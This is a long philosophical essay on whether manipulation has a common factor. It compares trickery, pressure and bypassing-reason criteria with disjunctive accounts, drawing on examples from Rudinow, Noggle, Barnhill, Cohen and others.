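# Does manipulation have a common factor? Disjunctive, unified and family-resemblance accounts

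## The tactics called manipulation, and three criteria that each miss some of them

Manipulation is a way of getting someone to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not. It includes guilt trips, flattery, misleading advertisements and emotional blackmail, and calling someone's conduct manipulative is usually a criticism. For a long time philosophers mentioned manipulation mostly in passing, in fields such as medical ethics, where a doctor who manipulates a patient into agreeing to an operation may not have obtained real consent. More recently they have asked what manipulation is, but they disagree, largely because the cases are so different from one another.

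Suppose that Tonya plans to do one thing and Irving wants her to do another. His reasons haven't changed her mind, and he is unwilling to use force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised by the philosopher Robert Noggle in March 2026) lists ten things Irving might try next. For example, he might charm Tonya into wanting to please him, exaggerate the advantages of his plan and the drawbacks of hers, or make her feel guilty. He might also convince her that her friends will scorn her (peer pressure), nag her until she gives in, make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his (gaslighting), or let her know that he will sulk and withdraw his friendship if she goes ahead (emotional blackmail).

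Most people would call most of these tactics manipulation. Yet Irving gives Tonya a false picture of her options when he exaggerates, but not when he nags, since she knows what he wants and that he will not stop until he gets it. In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Noggle had already asked what, if anything, unites such cases. His examples ranged from outright lies to the story of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly conditioned him to lecture from the hallway by paying attention only when he stepped towards the door.

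Small changes of detail also matter. Barnhill's draft *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper* compares pairs of similar cases. In one case, a father who wants his daughter Janice to save her money tells her all weekend that her trip to Brazil will make her parents sick with fear, until she feels guilty and cancels. In the companion case, Janice has embezzled from her employer, and her father tells her all weekend that it was wrong and that she should give the money back, until she feels guilty and returns it. Barnhill counts only the Brazil case as manipulation, and a good definition should explain why.

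All this is ordinary manipulation. Writers on free will also use the word for something far more drastic, the reprogramming of a whole mind. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, observes that neuroscientists who steer a man through a chip in his brain are certainly manipulating him, though it would be odd to complain that they are manipulative people; they relate to him roughly as an engineer does to a machine. The puzzle about what unites cases of manipulation concerns ordinary conduct like Irving's.

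### Neither persuasion nor coercion

Todd locates manipulation by contrasting it with two neighbouring kinds of influence, coercion and rational persuasion. Coercion is influence by force, or by threats too strong for the target reasonably to resist, as when Cody says to Valerie, "Your money or your life." Rational persuasion is influence by giving reasons one takes to be good, as when Rick, who works for a charity, asks Valerie for money by pointing out what he takes to be her moral reasons to help people in need. Neither man manipulates her. Irving, who has given up on offering reasons and will not use force, uses a method somewhere between the two. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, adds deception as a third neighbour of manipulation.

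Defining manipulation as any influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion seems to include too much. An applicant who wears a good suit to a job interview is trying to influence the panel. The suit coerces no one, and it is hardly a reason to hire, since it tells the panel almost nothing about what the applicant is like from day to day. Yet it seems odd to call wearing it manipulation. Todd discusses a similar case, a man who wears cologne on a date, and offers two explanations of why people hesitate to accuse him of manipulation. The tactic relies on general facts about human beings and needs no special knowledge of the other person, and anyone who agrees to a date knows that such things go on. Both explanations have some merit, but the first would also excuse most advertising, a result that Todd accepts and critics of advertising will reject.

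Calling the suit a harmless form of manipulation would run together two questions that the Stanford Encyclopedia separates. The identification question is which influences are manipulative, and the evaluation question is when and why manipulation is wrong. An interrogator who plays on a terrorist's guilt to find a hidden bomb seems to be manipulating the terrorist, and may be right to do so. Most philosophers therefore avoid defining manipulation as wrongful influence, so that they can first describe what someone did and then argue from the description to a verdict. The two questions do bear on each other, since anyone who showed that all manipulation is deception could use whatever explains the wrongness of deceiving to explain the wrongness of manipulating. But reclassifying the suit as harmless manipulation settles neither question. It leaves open how the harmless kind differs from the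 kind people complain about, which is close to what they wanted to know.

A definition of manipulation therefore needs more than "neither of the two." A condition is necessary for manipulation if nothing counts as manipulation without it, and sufficient if everything that meets it counts. A traditional definition states conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient. It can fail by missing real cases (being under-inclusive) or by letting in cases that are not manipulation (being over-inclusive). A single clear example is enough to show either fault.

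A common factor must be a feature that all manipulation has and other kinds of influence lack, and it must also explain why the cases belong together. Without the demand for an explanation, one could list every tactic that anyone has ever rightly called manipulative, join the items with "or", and define manipulation as whatever appears on the list. That definition would fit the cases perfectly, but it wouldn't explain what nagging has to do with gaslighting.

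Philosophers have mostly looked in three places: in the way an influence gets round reason, in trickery, and in pressure.

### Bypassing reason

Because manipulation contrasts with rational persuasion, it is natural to suppose that it bypasses people's rational or conscious deliberation. Subliminal advertising, as popularly imagined, would fit this description perfectly. A message to drink Coke flashes past too quickly for the viewer to notice, and the viewer then buys a Coke. Hypnosis and conditioning, in their exaggerated popular versions, would also fit. The philosopher Eric Cave describes a less exotic variety, motive manipulation, which works on motives the target is not conscious of having. In his example, a man has grudgingly agreed to see a play with a companion. On the way, he triggers her unconscious compulsion to check the stove, so she turns back and they miss the performance.

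Cave does not claim that all manipulation works like this. As a general definition it would be far too strict, because none of Irving's ten tactics bypasses Tonya's deliberation altogether. For example, when he tells her that her friends will scorn her, he is counting on her to think about it.

The usual fallback is to say that manipulation either bypasses reason or subverts it. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, tests successive versions of this claim. He starts with a candidate who is very sceptical about God and Scripture but quotes the Bible at public appearances to attract religious conservatives. The tactic doesn't bypass the voters' reason, since they have to infer that the candidate is like them and treat this as grounds for supporting him. Subverting reason might mean stirring up mental states that interfere with clear thinking, as officials do when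 they frighten the public before introducing a security bill. But a doctor in another of Gorin's cases doesn't do this. He wants a ninety-year-old patient to stop demanding an expensive treatment, so he tells her, truthfully, that 10 percent of patients do not survive it, rather than that 90 percent do. She decides against it. The doctor has only used a bias that she, like most people, already had.

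Perhaps, then, subverting reason means preventing it from doing its job, whoever is responsible for the flaw. Gorin offers a counterexample. Jacques is convinced that life would not be worth living without God. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, collects the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques reflects on them calmly, accepts them, and ends his life. His reasoning worked as it should by the standard of his own beliefs and values, but Gorin still thinks James manipulated him. Some readers will prefer to call James wicked but not manipulative. If Gorin is right, though, a person can manipulate with good arguments alone, and no account of the mental process through which an influence works will distinguish manipulation from persuasion.

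A milder form of the idea concerns only what the target is conscious of. In *The Concept of Manipulation* (1981), a paper on democracy and power, Alan Ware held that manipulators influence people who do not know or do not understand how they are being influenced. The best-known recent version comes from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who wrote in 2019 that "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning influence that the target is not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. Hidden influence covers priming, framing effects such as the doctor's 10 percent, misdirection and gaslighting. It also offers a simple explanation of why manipulation threatens autonomy. Governing oneself may require looking critically at one's own motives, and people cannot do this with an influence they do not notice.

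But nagging is not hidden, and neither are peer pressure and many guilt trips. Requiring only that the target could not easily find out does not help, because the target usually knows from the start. Barnhill points out that Janice may be fully aware that her father is working on her guilt, and how, and still feel guilty and cancel the trip. Barnhill seems right that manipulators prefer to hide what they are doing because it improves their chances, but that concealment is not part of what manipulation is.

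The loosest version of the idea drops hiddenness and requires only that the influence be non-rational. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". If any non-rational influence counts as a perversion, the definition includes far too much rather than too little. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets work on smokers' feelings and may tell them nothing new, yet Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby has argued that they are not obviously manipulative. The definition would also cover appeals to the Golden Rule, which have people imagine how it would feel to be on the receiving end, and would again cover the interview suit. In a pair of cases from Barnhill, a house seller bakes cookies before an open house because the smell will make visitors more inclined to make an offer, and a bakery worker puts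 fresh cookies in the window because the smell will bring in passers-by. Barnhill counts the seller as manipulative but not the baker, although the smell is a non-rational influence in both cases.

One could widen the notion of reason so that some appeals to emotion count as rational, since some fears, such as fear of lung cancer, are sensible. This is probably an improvement in itself. But the theorist then has to say which appeals to emotion respect reason, and the criterion that manipulation bypasses reason was supposed to settle that.

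### Trickery

A different tradition starts from deception. In *Manipulatory Politics* (1980), the political theorist Robert Goodin proposed a two-part test of whether the interference is deceptive and whether it goes against the putative will of the people subject to it. The deception need not be a lie. One of his examples is the renaming of the American War Department as the Department of Defense. Defense presupposes a threat, so people who accept the new name also accept, without examining it, the claim that somebody is threatening the country.

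Deception in a strict sense is probably too narrow a criterion even for cases that look like deception. In *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, Cohen (2023) revisits his earlier example of a company that makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm. Customers come to believe falsely that the pills are stronger than a rival's orange ones. The company has manipulated their judgement, though it has asserted nothing false and, in Cohen's view, implied nothing false either, because a colour is not a statement.

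Trickery accounts allow for this by treating deception as one kind of trickery. Vance Kasten, also in 1980, held that manipulators mislead their victims into doing something different in kind from what the victims intend, and he counted people led into inappropriate guilt among those victims. Claudia Mills, writing about politics in 1995, held that manipulators knowingly offer bad reasons disguised as good ones. Barnhill objects that the house seller's cookies are not a reason disguised as anything. She builds instead on Noggle's 1996 proposal that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. In a 2014 paper she added that the lapse must be of a kind that is typically or probably not in the target's interest. In general terms, trickery is getting someone to adopt a faulty belief, desire, emotion or pattern of attention.

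The trickery account covers many cases and explains them well. Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy. The gaslighter gives the victim a mistaken view of how far she can trust her own mind. The account also classifies Janice's two weekends correctly, since guilt is out of place over a holiday in Brazil but not over embezzlement. Dunstan (2023), in *Manipulation and Influence*, a doctoral thesis that develops the account, applies the same reasoning to tobacco warnings. Smokers mostly know the risks, but the risks are distant and easy to ignore. A shocking picture that brings them to mind when they matter is not a trick, because it makes the smoker's fear and attention fit the danger better.

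Emotional blackmail is a problem for the account. Suppose Irving tells Tonya that he will end their friendship if she goes ahead with her plan, and he means it. Tonya believes him, is sad at the prospect of losing a friendship she values, weighs that loss against her plan and gives way. It is hard to identify a faulty state here, since every belief she has acquired is true and her sadness is proportionate to what she would lose. Peer pressure can have the same structure when the friends' scorn is real. So can nagging, since a parent who buys a toy to get some peace has made no mistake about what it takes to get it. These are probably among the first examples of manipulation that come to mind.

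The trickery criterion may also count some cases that are not manipulation. Todd borrows an example from Joel Rudinow, in which a man at a fork in the road sends travellers bound for Pinsk to Minsk instead. In Todd's version, the man gets a dollar for every car that arrives in Minsk. He has deceived the travellers, and Todd thinks they would say he had duped them, but probably not that he had manipulated them. Todd suspects the trick is too unsophisticated, because it relies only on the general habit of trusting what strangers say. This judgement is less firm than the one about emotional blackmail, and a trickery theorist can plausibly reject it. Those who accept it will want to know what, besides inducing a false belief, makes a trick manipulative.

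### Pressure

An early and influential view modeled on emotional blackmail appears in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. They imagine a physician who makes clear that he will be upset if the patient does not take a certain drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best course, but he is intimidated, and he agrees because doing so seems likely to improve relations with his doctor. The physician has not persuaded him, nor has he coerced him, since refusing would be awkward and hard but not overwhelmingly difficult. Faden, Beauchamp and King class such in-between cases as manipulation.

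On this view, manipulation is pressure short of coercion: the influencer makes someone worse off for not doing what the influencer wants. It lies on a scale between persuasion, which involves no pressure, and coercion. Joel Feinberg described a longer scale that runs from compulsion through coercion to manipulation, persuasion, enticement and simple requests, and he placed the line between forcing people to act and merely getting them to act somewhere around manipulation and persuasion. In 1992, Michael Kligman and Charles Culver argued that influence becomes manipulative when the influencer stops trying to convince the other person in good faith and sets out to engineer assent by pressing on "the manipulable features" of that person's motives, a phrase that partly relies on the idea being defined. Influence becomes coercive when the incentives are so strong that no one could reasonably expect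 a rational person to resist them.

The scale easily explains nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail, which neither of the other criteria can do, but it misses deception. Iago makes Othello believe that his wife has betrayed him, rather than penalizing him for trusting her. A stage magician's misdirection, used dishonestly, puts no pressure on anyone, and neither does the doctor who says 10 percent. Deceit therefore needs a separate scale, so manipulation can't be a middling degree of one thing.

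Pressure is also not always manipulative. A library that fines borrowers for late returns puts pressure on them that falls well short of coercion, but it does not manipulate them. Kligman and Culver could plausibly answer that the fine does not play on a weakness, but their criterion would then depend less on pressure than on what makes something a weakness.

Pressure has been put forward as a sufficient condition for manipulation, but hardly anyone has defended it as a necessary one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia acknowledges, most writers who link manipulation to pressure claim only that some manipulation is pressure. Faden and Beauchamp, for instance, recognise a separate psychological kind, which works by changing mental processes other than those involved in understanding.

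### Keeping one criterion and narrowing the word

A theorist whose criterion misses some cases can keep it by arguing either that those cases are not really manipulation or that, on closer inspection, they meet the criterion after all. Ordinary speech is loose, and a good theory may correct it, as zoology corrected people who counted whales as fish. The most determined defender of this approach, the narrowing reply, is Radim Bělohrad.

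Bělohrad (2019), in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that manipulation essentially involves deception about the manipulator's intentions, though the influence itself may be in plain view. The deception need not succeed. Bělohrad compares it to lying, since a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. Someone who projects a false intention has likewise done everything that manipulation requires, even if the target sees through it. A mother who says "after all I went through in raising you" may be presenting a bid for obedience as hurt feelings, and she is not being candid even if her daughter recognizes the bid. Bělohrad's test is whether the manipulator could be explicit about her intentions and still succeed, and he thinks that she could not.

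Cohen disputes this. He counts the mother's speech as transparent manipulation and gives other examples. In one, a parent who wants a camping trip interrupts a discussion that both parents had agreed to settle between themselves by calling out to the children, "Who wants to go on a camping trip?" In another, Dan, feeling lazy, tells John that a maths problem is too hard for him but that John will surely solve it in no time. John knows that he is susceptible to this kind of flattery, and does the problem. Cohen argues that the test of explicitness measures the wrong thing. Making someone feel guilty requires acting in a guilt-inducing way, and announcing that one could do so is a different act. If the announcement produces no guilt, that does not show that the original act worked because of concealment. He also cites placebos that doctors prescribe openly and that seem to help anyway. This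 second argument is weaker, since a defender of Bělohrad can reply that a doctor who explains the pill honestly is not manipulating the patient.

Even if Bělohrad is right about the mother, some influencers project no false intention. Rudinow described a wife who openly tries to keep her husband at home by seducing him. Bělohrad explains that she can afford to be open because she is certain he cannot resist. Cohen reads him as classifying such cases as coercion, and replies that this has several consequences he considers absurd. If open seduction were coercion, an unfaithful husband could escape all blame by showing that someone had overtly seduced him, and sex that followed an open seduction would count as non-consensual. Two spouses who openly seduced each other, each knowing what the other was doing and content to continue, would be coercing each other. Doctors who prescribe a company's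 drug after some pleasant attention from an attractive sales representative would be acting under coercion, even though the influence is very mild and they know exactly why she is there. Cohen adds that knowing about an influence normally gives a person more control over their response, so it would be strange if openness turned manipulation into something harsher.

These replies work against the claim that all open manipulation is coercion. But in a note, Bělohrad grants a reviewer's suggestion that one such case may be neither coercion nor manipulation, and doubts that there is a fitting name for so specific a kind of influence. That is reasonable for a single odd case, but much less so if nagging, open peer pressure and sincere emotional blackmail all have to go into the same category. The category would then be large and familiar, and English speakers already call it manipulation.

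A weaker version of the view requires only that manipulators be able to deny their aims, not that they deceive anyone about them. In Whitfield's *On the concept of political manipulation* (2020), manipulators use methods that obscure their intentions and make them deniable. The article is about politics, where the concern is interference with citizens that falls short of coercion, and deniability does seem to be a mark of manipulation there. A politician who speaks in hints wants to be able to say later that he meant nothing by them. The account fits ordinary manipulation less well. A teenager who nags for a new phone could not plausibly deny wanting it, and has no wish to. Adolescents who press a friend to smoke make no secret of what they want. Defending the account would require showing that such tactics work, or count as manipulation, only when their users could disown the aim, and that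 looks false.

Dunstan openly narrows the concept in a different way. He agrees that pressure deserves to be called manipulation, but sets it aside because he thinks it is a simpler influence and that trickery is the "true" concept. His example is someone who wants a particular library room for himself and makes it uncomfortably hot whenever he is away, so that other readers choose cooler ones. He could have achieved much the same by locking the door. The other readers are responding sensibly to a worse room, and nothing has gone wrong in their minds. Dunstan is willing to give up a few intuitions because he thinks clarifying a concept always overturns some.

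Dunstan also tries to fit some pressure cases into the trickery account. Sarah is cutting down on her drinking. Her friend Percy keeps buying her drinks and calls her ungrateful when she declines, and she ends up drunk. Dunstan at one point describes this as pressure, but under the trickery account he redescribes it as temptation, in which Percy puts a drink in front of her and inflames a desire that she has strong reason not to act on. This is convincing for Sarah, since she does want the drink. It would not work for a boy who finds cigarettes disgusting but smokes one because his friends will otherwise drop him. No one has inflamed a desire to smoke in him. He smokes because he wants to keep his friends, a desire he already had and has good reason to have. Dunstan's own example of a child who pesters his father for a toy is similar, because once the pestering has begun, buying the toy really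 is the father's better option. Dunstan has to say that the cases he cannot redescribe are not manipulation in the true sense.

Barnhill reaches much the same conclusion. She distinguishes manipulating a person, which produces a faulty response, from manipulating a situation so that the sensible response is the one the manipulator wants. The camping trip is an example of the second kind. She acknowledges that she has no account that unifies the two, and asks readers to disregard the camping trip. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, also observes that the term applies both to tactics that work on the target's state of mind and to tactics that change the target's situation, and lists this among the reasons manipulation is hard to distinguish from other forms of power.

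Narrowing the definition of manipulation excludes some cases that people ordinarily call manipulation. Some loss of this kind is tolerable, and a theorist with a limited purpose may not need the excluded cases. The more serious difficulty is that defenders of any account can use the same method. If a defender of trickery may dismiss nagging, a defender of pressure may dismiss Iago, and could even claim a better excuse, since what Iago does already has a name, deception. Zoologists who stopped classifying whales as fish had reasons that did not depend on already preferring one definition of fish. Dunstan does offer a reason for favoring trickery, that it engages more deeply with a person's beliefs, desires and goals. That may make trickery a more rewarding subject for a thesis, but it does not show that trickery is what people have been talking about when they complain of manipulation.

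Narrowing the class also doesn't explain why people group the cases together in the first place. Dunstan suggests that they call the overheated room manipulation because they picture someone interfering improperly with their choices, like a scientist who shifts the walls of a maze while a mouse runs through it, and no one wants to be treated that way. This is a good suggestion, but people who have been tricked don't want to be treated that way either. If that thought explains why people use the word in both kinds of case, it is a reason to keep both in the class and look harder for what they share.

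Three positions remain for anyone who wants to count the leftover cases as manipulation. On a disjunctive account, an influence is manipulative if it meets any one of several criteria, such as being trickery or being pressure, and the two need not have anything else in common. On a unified account, all manipulation shares a feature more basic than the three criteria, which is present in nagging as well as in lies. On a family-resemblance account, cases of manipulation are linked by overlapping similarities, with no feature common to them all.

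## The disjunctive view that manipulation is any one of several things

Joel Rudinow's *Manipulation* (1978), one of the first philosophical papers on the subject, begins by proposing that someone attempts to manipulate another person if and only if he tries to influence that person's behavior by deception, by pressure, or by playing on a supposed weakness. Any one of these disjuncts is enough, so the definition counts both Iago and a nagging child as manipulators. It also covers failed manipulation, because it defines the attempt. The weakness need only be supposed, so whether the third disjunct applies depends on what the manipulator believes about the other person.

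Rudinow dropped pressure as a separate disjunct. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, he decided that pressure is manipulative only when the influencer directs it at some supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. Applying pressure of that kind is already playing on a weakness, so a separate disjunct would add only pressure that isn't manipulative, such as the library's fine for late books. His final definition has two disjuncts, deception and playing on a supposed weakness.

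His best-known example requires both. Smith asks for a bed at a psychiatric hospital, but the psychiatrist thinks he is faking an illness and turns him away. Smith then convinces a policeman that he is suicidal. The policeman brings him back to the hospital, and the psychiatrist, who still doesn't believe him, now has little choice but to admit him. Smith has deceived the policeman and pressured the psychiatrist without impairing the psychiatrist's judgment. It seems natural to say that he manipulated both men.

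The psychiatrist's "weakness" is odd because it comes from his job rather than from his character or reasoning. He cannot safely refuse a patient whom the police have brought in as suicidal. In a footnote to *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle read Rudinow as holding that manipulators maneuver people into situations with very limited options. That fits the psychiatrist much better than the policeman. So "weakness" already has to cover both flaws in people and awkward positions they are in.

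Requiring that the target be unable to resist also seems too strong. A child who pesters his father for a toy supposes only that his father probably won't hold out. If the father could not resist, the pestering would begin to look like coercion. A defender of Rudinow should probably say that the weakness makes resistance unlikely or difficult.

### Lists for doctors, marketers and researchers

Most later disjunctive accounts addressed practical problems. Tom Tomlinson (1986) was writing about physicians' influence on their patients' choices. Shlomo Sher (2011) wanted criteria that marketers could apply to their own tactics. On his account, a tactic is manipulative if the marketer intends it to undermine what the marketer believes is the audience's normal decision-making process, either by deception or by playing on a vulnerability in that process. The two disjuncts are close to Rudinow's,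 but Sher requires the intent to undermine decision-making in both cases.

Mandava and Millum (2013) give the most detailed list, in *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants*. They start with a Dr. Khan, who is struggling to recruit patients for a trial of a blood-pressure drug. A colleague advises him to have the nurse show patients into his office, make them wait, and receive them from behind his desk in a white coat and stethoscope, because these people don't like to say no to doctors. Dr. Khan would not be lying to or threatening anyone, and Mandava and Millum ask what, if anything, would be wrong with following this advice.

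They distinguish three kinds of manipulation. *Deceptive manipulation* misleads people about facts relevant to their decision. For example, Bill tells Anne that his bicycle is in perfect shape, knowing that it isn't, and she buys it for a hundred dollars. *Motivational manipulation* gets people to act on desires that they would, on reflection, reject as reasons. A member of the Hare Krishna movement hands a passer-by a flower as a gift and then asks for a donation. The passer-by has no interest in supporting the movement, but she feels bad about walking on with the flower, so she donates. *Circumstantial manipulation* changes people's options by illegitimate means, so that what the manipulator wants becomes the most reasonable thing to do. Peter invites John to an expensive restaurant and pretends to have forgotten his wallet when the bill comes, so John pays for both of them.

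Mandava and Millum say they are building on Rudinow, and that motivational and circumstantial manipulation are two ways of playing on a weakness. This helps explain the psychiatrist's case, which resembles John's because in both a deception sets up the situation but the victim sees the facts clearly when making the final decision. Peter deceives John himself, however, whereas Smith corners the psychiatrist by deceiving a policeman.

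Mandava and Millum stipulate their definition rather than trying to capture the everyday word, because they doubt that "manipulation" in ordinary English refers to a single unified concept and they care more about the ethics of recruiting research subjects than about the concept. They contrast their definition with Faden and Beauchamp's, which is also disjunctive but treats manipulation as a catch-all for non-coercively altering another person's choices or non-persuasively altering that person's perception of them. This includes ordinary offers. If Mudit offers Frank twenty dollars to wash his car, he alters Frank's choices without coercing him, but no one would complain that Frank was manipulated. Mandava and Millum exclude offers because they respect Frank's autonomy, his right to decide for himself, while the three kinds of manipulation on their own list all disrespect it.

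That makes Mandava and Millum's account rather less disjunctive than it first appears. They say they want to capture all the non-coercive ways of motivating people that disrespect autonomy. That phrase could serve as their definition on its own, with the list as a guide to the forms such disrespect takes. They are sceptical that the everyday word has a common factor, but the sense they stipulate does have something like one, and it is moral.

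Even a list drawn up this carefully doesn't catch everything. Irving, for example, sincerely warns Tonya that he will end their friendship. Mandava and Millum define coercion as proposing to make someone worse off for not complying, and Irving appears to do that. But they add in a note that whether a proposal is a threat depends on the baseline, which may be how well off the target would otherwise be or how well off she ought to be. If Irving is entitled to end the friendship, he has not threatened Tonya on the second, moral baseline. He also hasn't deceived her or obviously used illegitimate means, and she may well endorse her desire to keep a friend. His emotional blackmail is then either coercion or something with no clear place on the list.

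### Mixtures of coercion and deception

Others who noticed that manipulation resembles both deception and coercion have tried to place it between them. Sapir Handelman opened his book on manipulation by saying that it is not exactly coercion, not precisely persuasion and not quite like deception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, his work suggests a space with several dimensions. One line runs from rational persuasion to coercion as the pressure increases, and another runs from rational persuasion to outright lying. Manipulation lies in the region between persuasion, coercion and lying. Handelman adds a third dimension for how much control the influencer exerts.

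This two-dimensional space improves on the single scale of pressure, which had no place for deceit. Nagging can sit partway towards coercion, a misleading hint partway towards lying, and a guilt trip that exaggerates somewhere in the middle. But the library's fine also sits partway towards coercion, and it isn't manipulative. The space can show how much pressure or deceit a tactic contains, but we still have to decide which parts of the space count as manipulation. It is also unclear why tactics that depart from persuasion in two quite different directions should form one kind of thing, which was the original puzzle.

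The Stanford Encyclopedia takes Patricia Greenspan to hold a "conjunctive" theory, on which manipulation contains elements of both coercion and deception. This would replace the "or" in Rudinow's approach with "and". It would also be easy to refute, since sincere peer pressure involves no deception and misdirection need not involve pressure. If either is manipulation, manipulation does not require both elements.

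Greenspan's *The Problem with Manipulation* (2003) is more cautious. She says that cases of manipulation "seem to have a foot in both" coercion and deception, and partly for that reason do not fit squarely into either. Her example is the psychology class that conditioned its behaviorist professor to move around the room. In a way the students threaten him with a loss of attention, and in a way they keep him in the dark, because he doesn't know that they have planned it. But she denies that she is spelling out the conditions of manipulation, and several of her examples contain no deception. In one, a faculty expects everyone to announce a vote aloud before the secret ballot, which makes dissent harder even though everybody can see what is going on. In another, a colleague habitually approaches you just before class with some "urgent" matter that needs your agreement, and his agitation is contagious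 even though you have long since seen through it. Greenspan wants to explain what is objectionable about manipulation when something is, and she answers that the manipulator takes an unfair share of power over the other person's choice, "whether by deception or some other means." She therefore doesn't seem to have held the theory that the pure cases refute.

### One word for two minerals

A disjunctive account has the advantage of covering cases that each single criterion leaves out. It can also explain each case by whichever criterion fits. A disjunctivist can say that the boy who smokes to keep his friends was pressured by them, which seems to be what happened, without having to look for a faulty mental state in him.

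One complaint about the disjunctive view is that a list doesn't explain what unifies manipulation. The disjunctivist can reply that there may be no unity to explain. For centuries people used the word "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which chemists eventually found to have different compositions. No one concluded that both must contain a third, deeper substance. "Jade" is still a good word, and the correct account of jade is that it is either jadeite or nephrite.

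The philosopher Jaegwon Kim used the example of jade in 1992 to make a point about disjunctive kinds. Suppose someone tests many jade samples, finds a certain property in all of them, and then discovers that every sample was jadeite. The results are good evidence about jadeite, but they don't support a generalization about jade as such, because finding a property in jadeite gives no reason to expect it in nephrite, the other mineral called jade.

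Something similar may be true of manipulation. Mandava and Millum argue that deceptive manipulation makes consent invalid. Anne agreed to buy a working bicycle and did not get one. But the woman with the flower knew what she was giving and to whom, and could have walked away, so her consent was valid and she could not later demand the money back. John's consent to pay for dinner was also valid, since he could have paid his half and left. Someone who had studied only cases like Anne's and concluded that manipulation invalidates consent would have made the same mistake as the person with the jadeite samples. This difference is probably the best evidence that the items on the list are different kinds of thing, but it is not conclusive, since varieties of a single kind can also differ in important ways, as venomous and non-venomous snakes do.

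The comparison with jade has another weakness. People had one word for two minerals because the minerals look alike, both carve well, and telling them apart takes some chemistry. But no one mistakes nagging for lying. If trickery and pressure are as different as the disjunctivist thinks, and everyone can see that they are, it is surprising that English speakers call both of them manipulation.

Perhaps the explanation is historical. Cohen points out that "manipulation" comes from the Latin for hand and originally meant handling, and that its first recorded English use for psychological control dates only from 1828. Speakers might have extended the word to deceivers and to people who apply pressure without anyone deciding that the two belonged together. But both extensions caught on, so speakers presumably found something in both kinds of conduct that resembled handling, and it is fair to ask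 what that was.

### A disjunction keeps every false alarm

The claim that a list covers the cases also needs checking. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Michael Klenk (2024) describes the traditional standard as capturing all and only the cases of manipulation. Lists do well at including the cases of manipulation, but they tend to include other cases too, and a small artificial example shows why.

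This example has seven cases of manipulation and four innocent cases. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat each case as having exactly one of three features: trickery, pressure or bypassing reason. Three of the manipulative cases involve trickery (a lie, a piece of gaslighting and a guilt trip over something innocent), and three involve pressure (nagging, open peer pressure and sincere emotional blackmail). The seventh is a subliminal advertisement that bypasses the viewer's reason. Among the innocent cases, a customer bargaining over a used car pressures the seller by threatening to walk away. The other three bypass reason in a loose sense: a traveler believes a trusted friend's directions without examining them, a graphic warning puts a smoker off cigarettes, and an applicant dresses up for an interview.

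In the table, a false alarm is an innocent case that a definition counts as manipulation.

| Definition | Manipulative cases missed (of 7) | False alarms (of 4) | Errors in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trickery | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Pressure | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Bypassing reason | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Any of the three | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Trickery or pressure | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Trickery and pressure together | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The full disjunction finds every case of manipulation, but it also counts every innocent case as manipulation, and it makes no fewer errors in total than trickery alone. This pattern is general, because a disjunction misses a case only if all its disjuncts miss it, and wrongly counts a case if any one of them does. Let *M* be the set of manipulative cases and *T*, *P* and *B* the sets that the three criteria pick out. The disjunction's false alarms are (*T* ∪ *P* ∪ *B*) \ *M*, which equals (*T* \ *M*)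 ∪ (*P* \ *M*) ∪ (*B* \ *M*). Adding a disjunct can therefore reduce the misses but never remove a false alarm. Joining the criteria with "and" has the reverse effect, which is why the conjunctive theory does so badly in the last row.

The table also shows that a shorter list can be better than a longer one. Adding "bypassing reason" to "trickery or pressure" captures the subliminal advertisement but introduces three new false alarms. Whether the addition is worthwhile depends on what the definition is for. Someone concerned mainly with safety may accept false alarms to avoid missing any cases, as Kenton and colleagues did with their broad definition for AI language agents, but someone who wants to know what manipulation is cannot accept them.

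A disjunctivist might dispute some of the verdicts, such as the one that the interview outfit isn't manipulative. Cohen himself classifies similar cases both ways. He opens his book with an ordinary morning full of manipulations, including choosing clothes to impress possible collaborators and giving a grouchy landlord a big smile. A few pages later, he uses a smile for a clerk and smart clothes for an interview as examples of influence that normally isn't manipulative, though he allows that it depends on the description. If the outfit does count as manipulation, the full disjunction improves by only one case, from four false alarms to three, while trickery alone misses five cases instead of four.

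Other disputed cases count against the disjunctive view. Cohen describes a man who wakes up in a foul mood. A passer-by asks him whether the street leads to the market. He knows that it does, but he wants to avoid a conversation, so he says "No clue!" and the passer-by moves on. The man has lied, but it seems odd to say that he manipulated anyone. Cohen argues that a manipulator has to work on something in the other person's psychology, while a flat lie like this one requires no thought about the person. If he is right, treating trickery as sufficient for manipulation wrongly counts some lies as manipulation, and any disjunctive account that lists trickery makes the same mistake.

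The same rule resolves a dispute about a more elaborate definition. Gorin, as Cohen reports, holds that manipulation is deliberate, non-coercive influence that meets at least one of four conditions. The manipulator may believe the other person lacks sufficient reason to do what he wants. He may believe there is sufficient reason, but not be motivated by it. He may be motivated by it, but lead the person to act on some other ground. Or he may use means, such as framing effects, that do not reliably track reasons. Cohen objects that the definition gives no guidance on which condition to apply, and offers two versions of a story. In one, Dina asks David whether she should go to a party. He truthfully tells her about the useful people she would meet there, while hoping she will bring the friend he is keen on. In the other, David brings up the party himself, and he knows Dina is interested in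 him. Cohen thinks that only the second David manipulates her, and that the definition gives no basis for using a stricter condition in one case than in the other.

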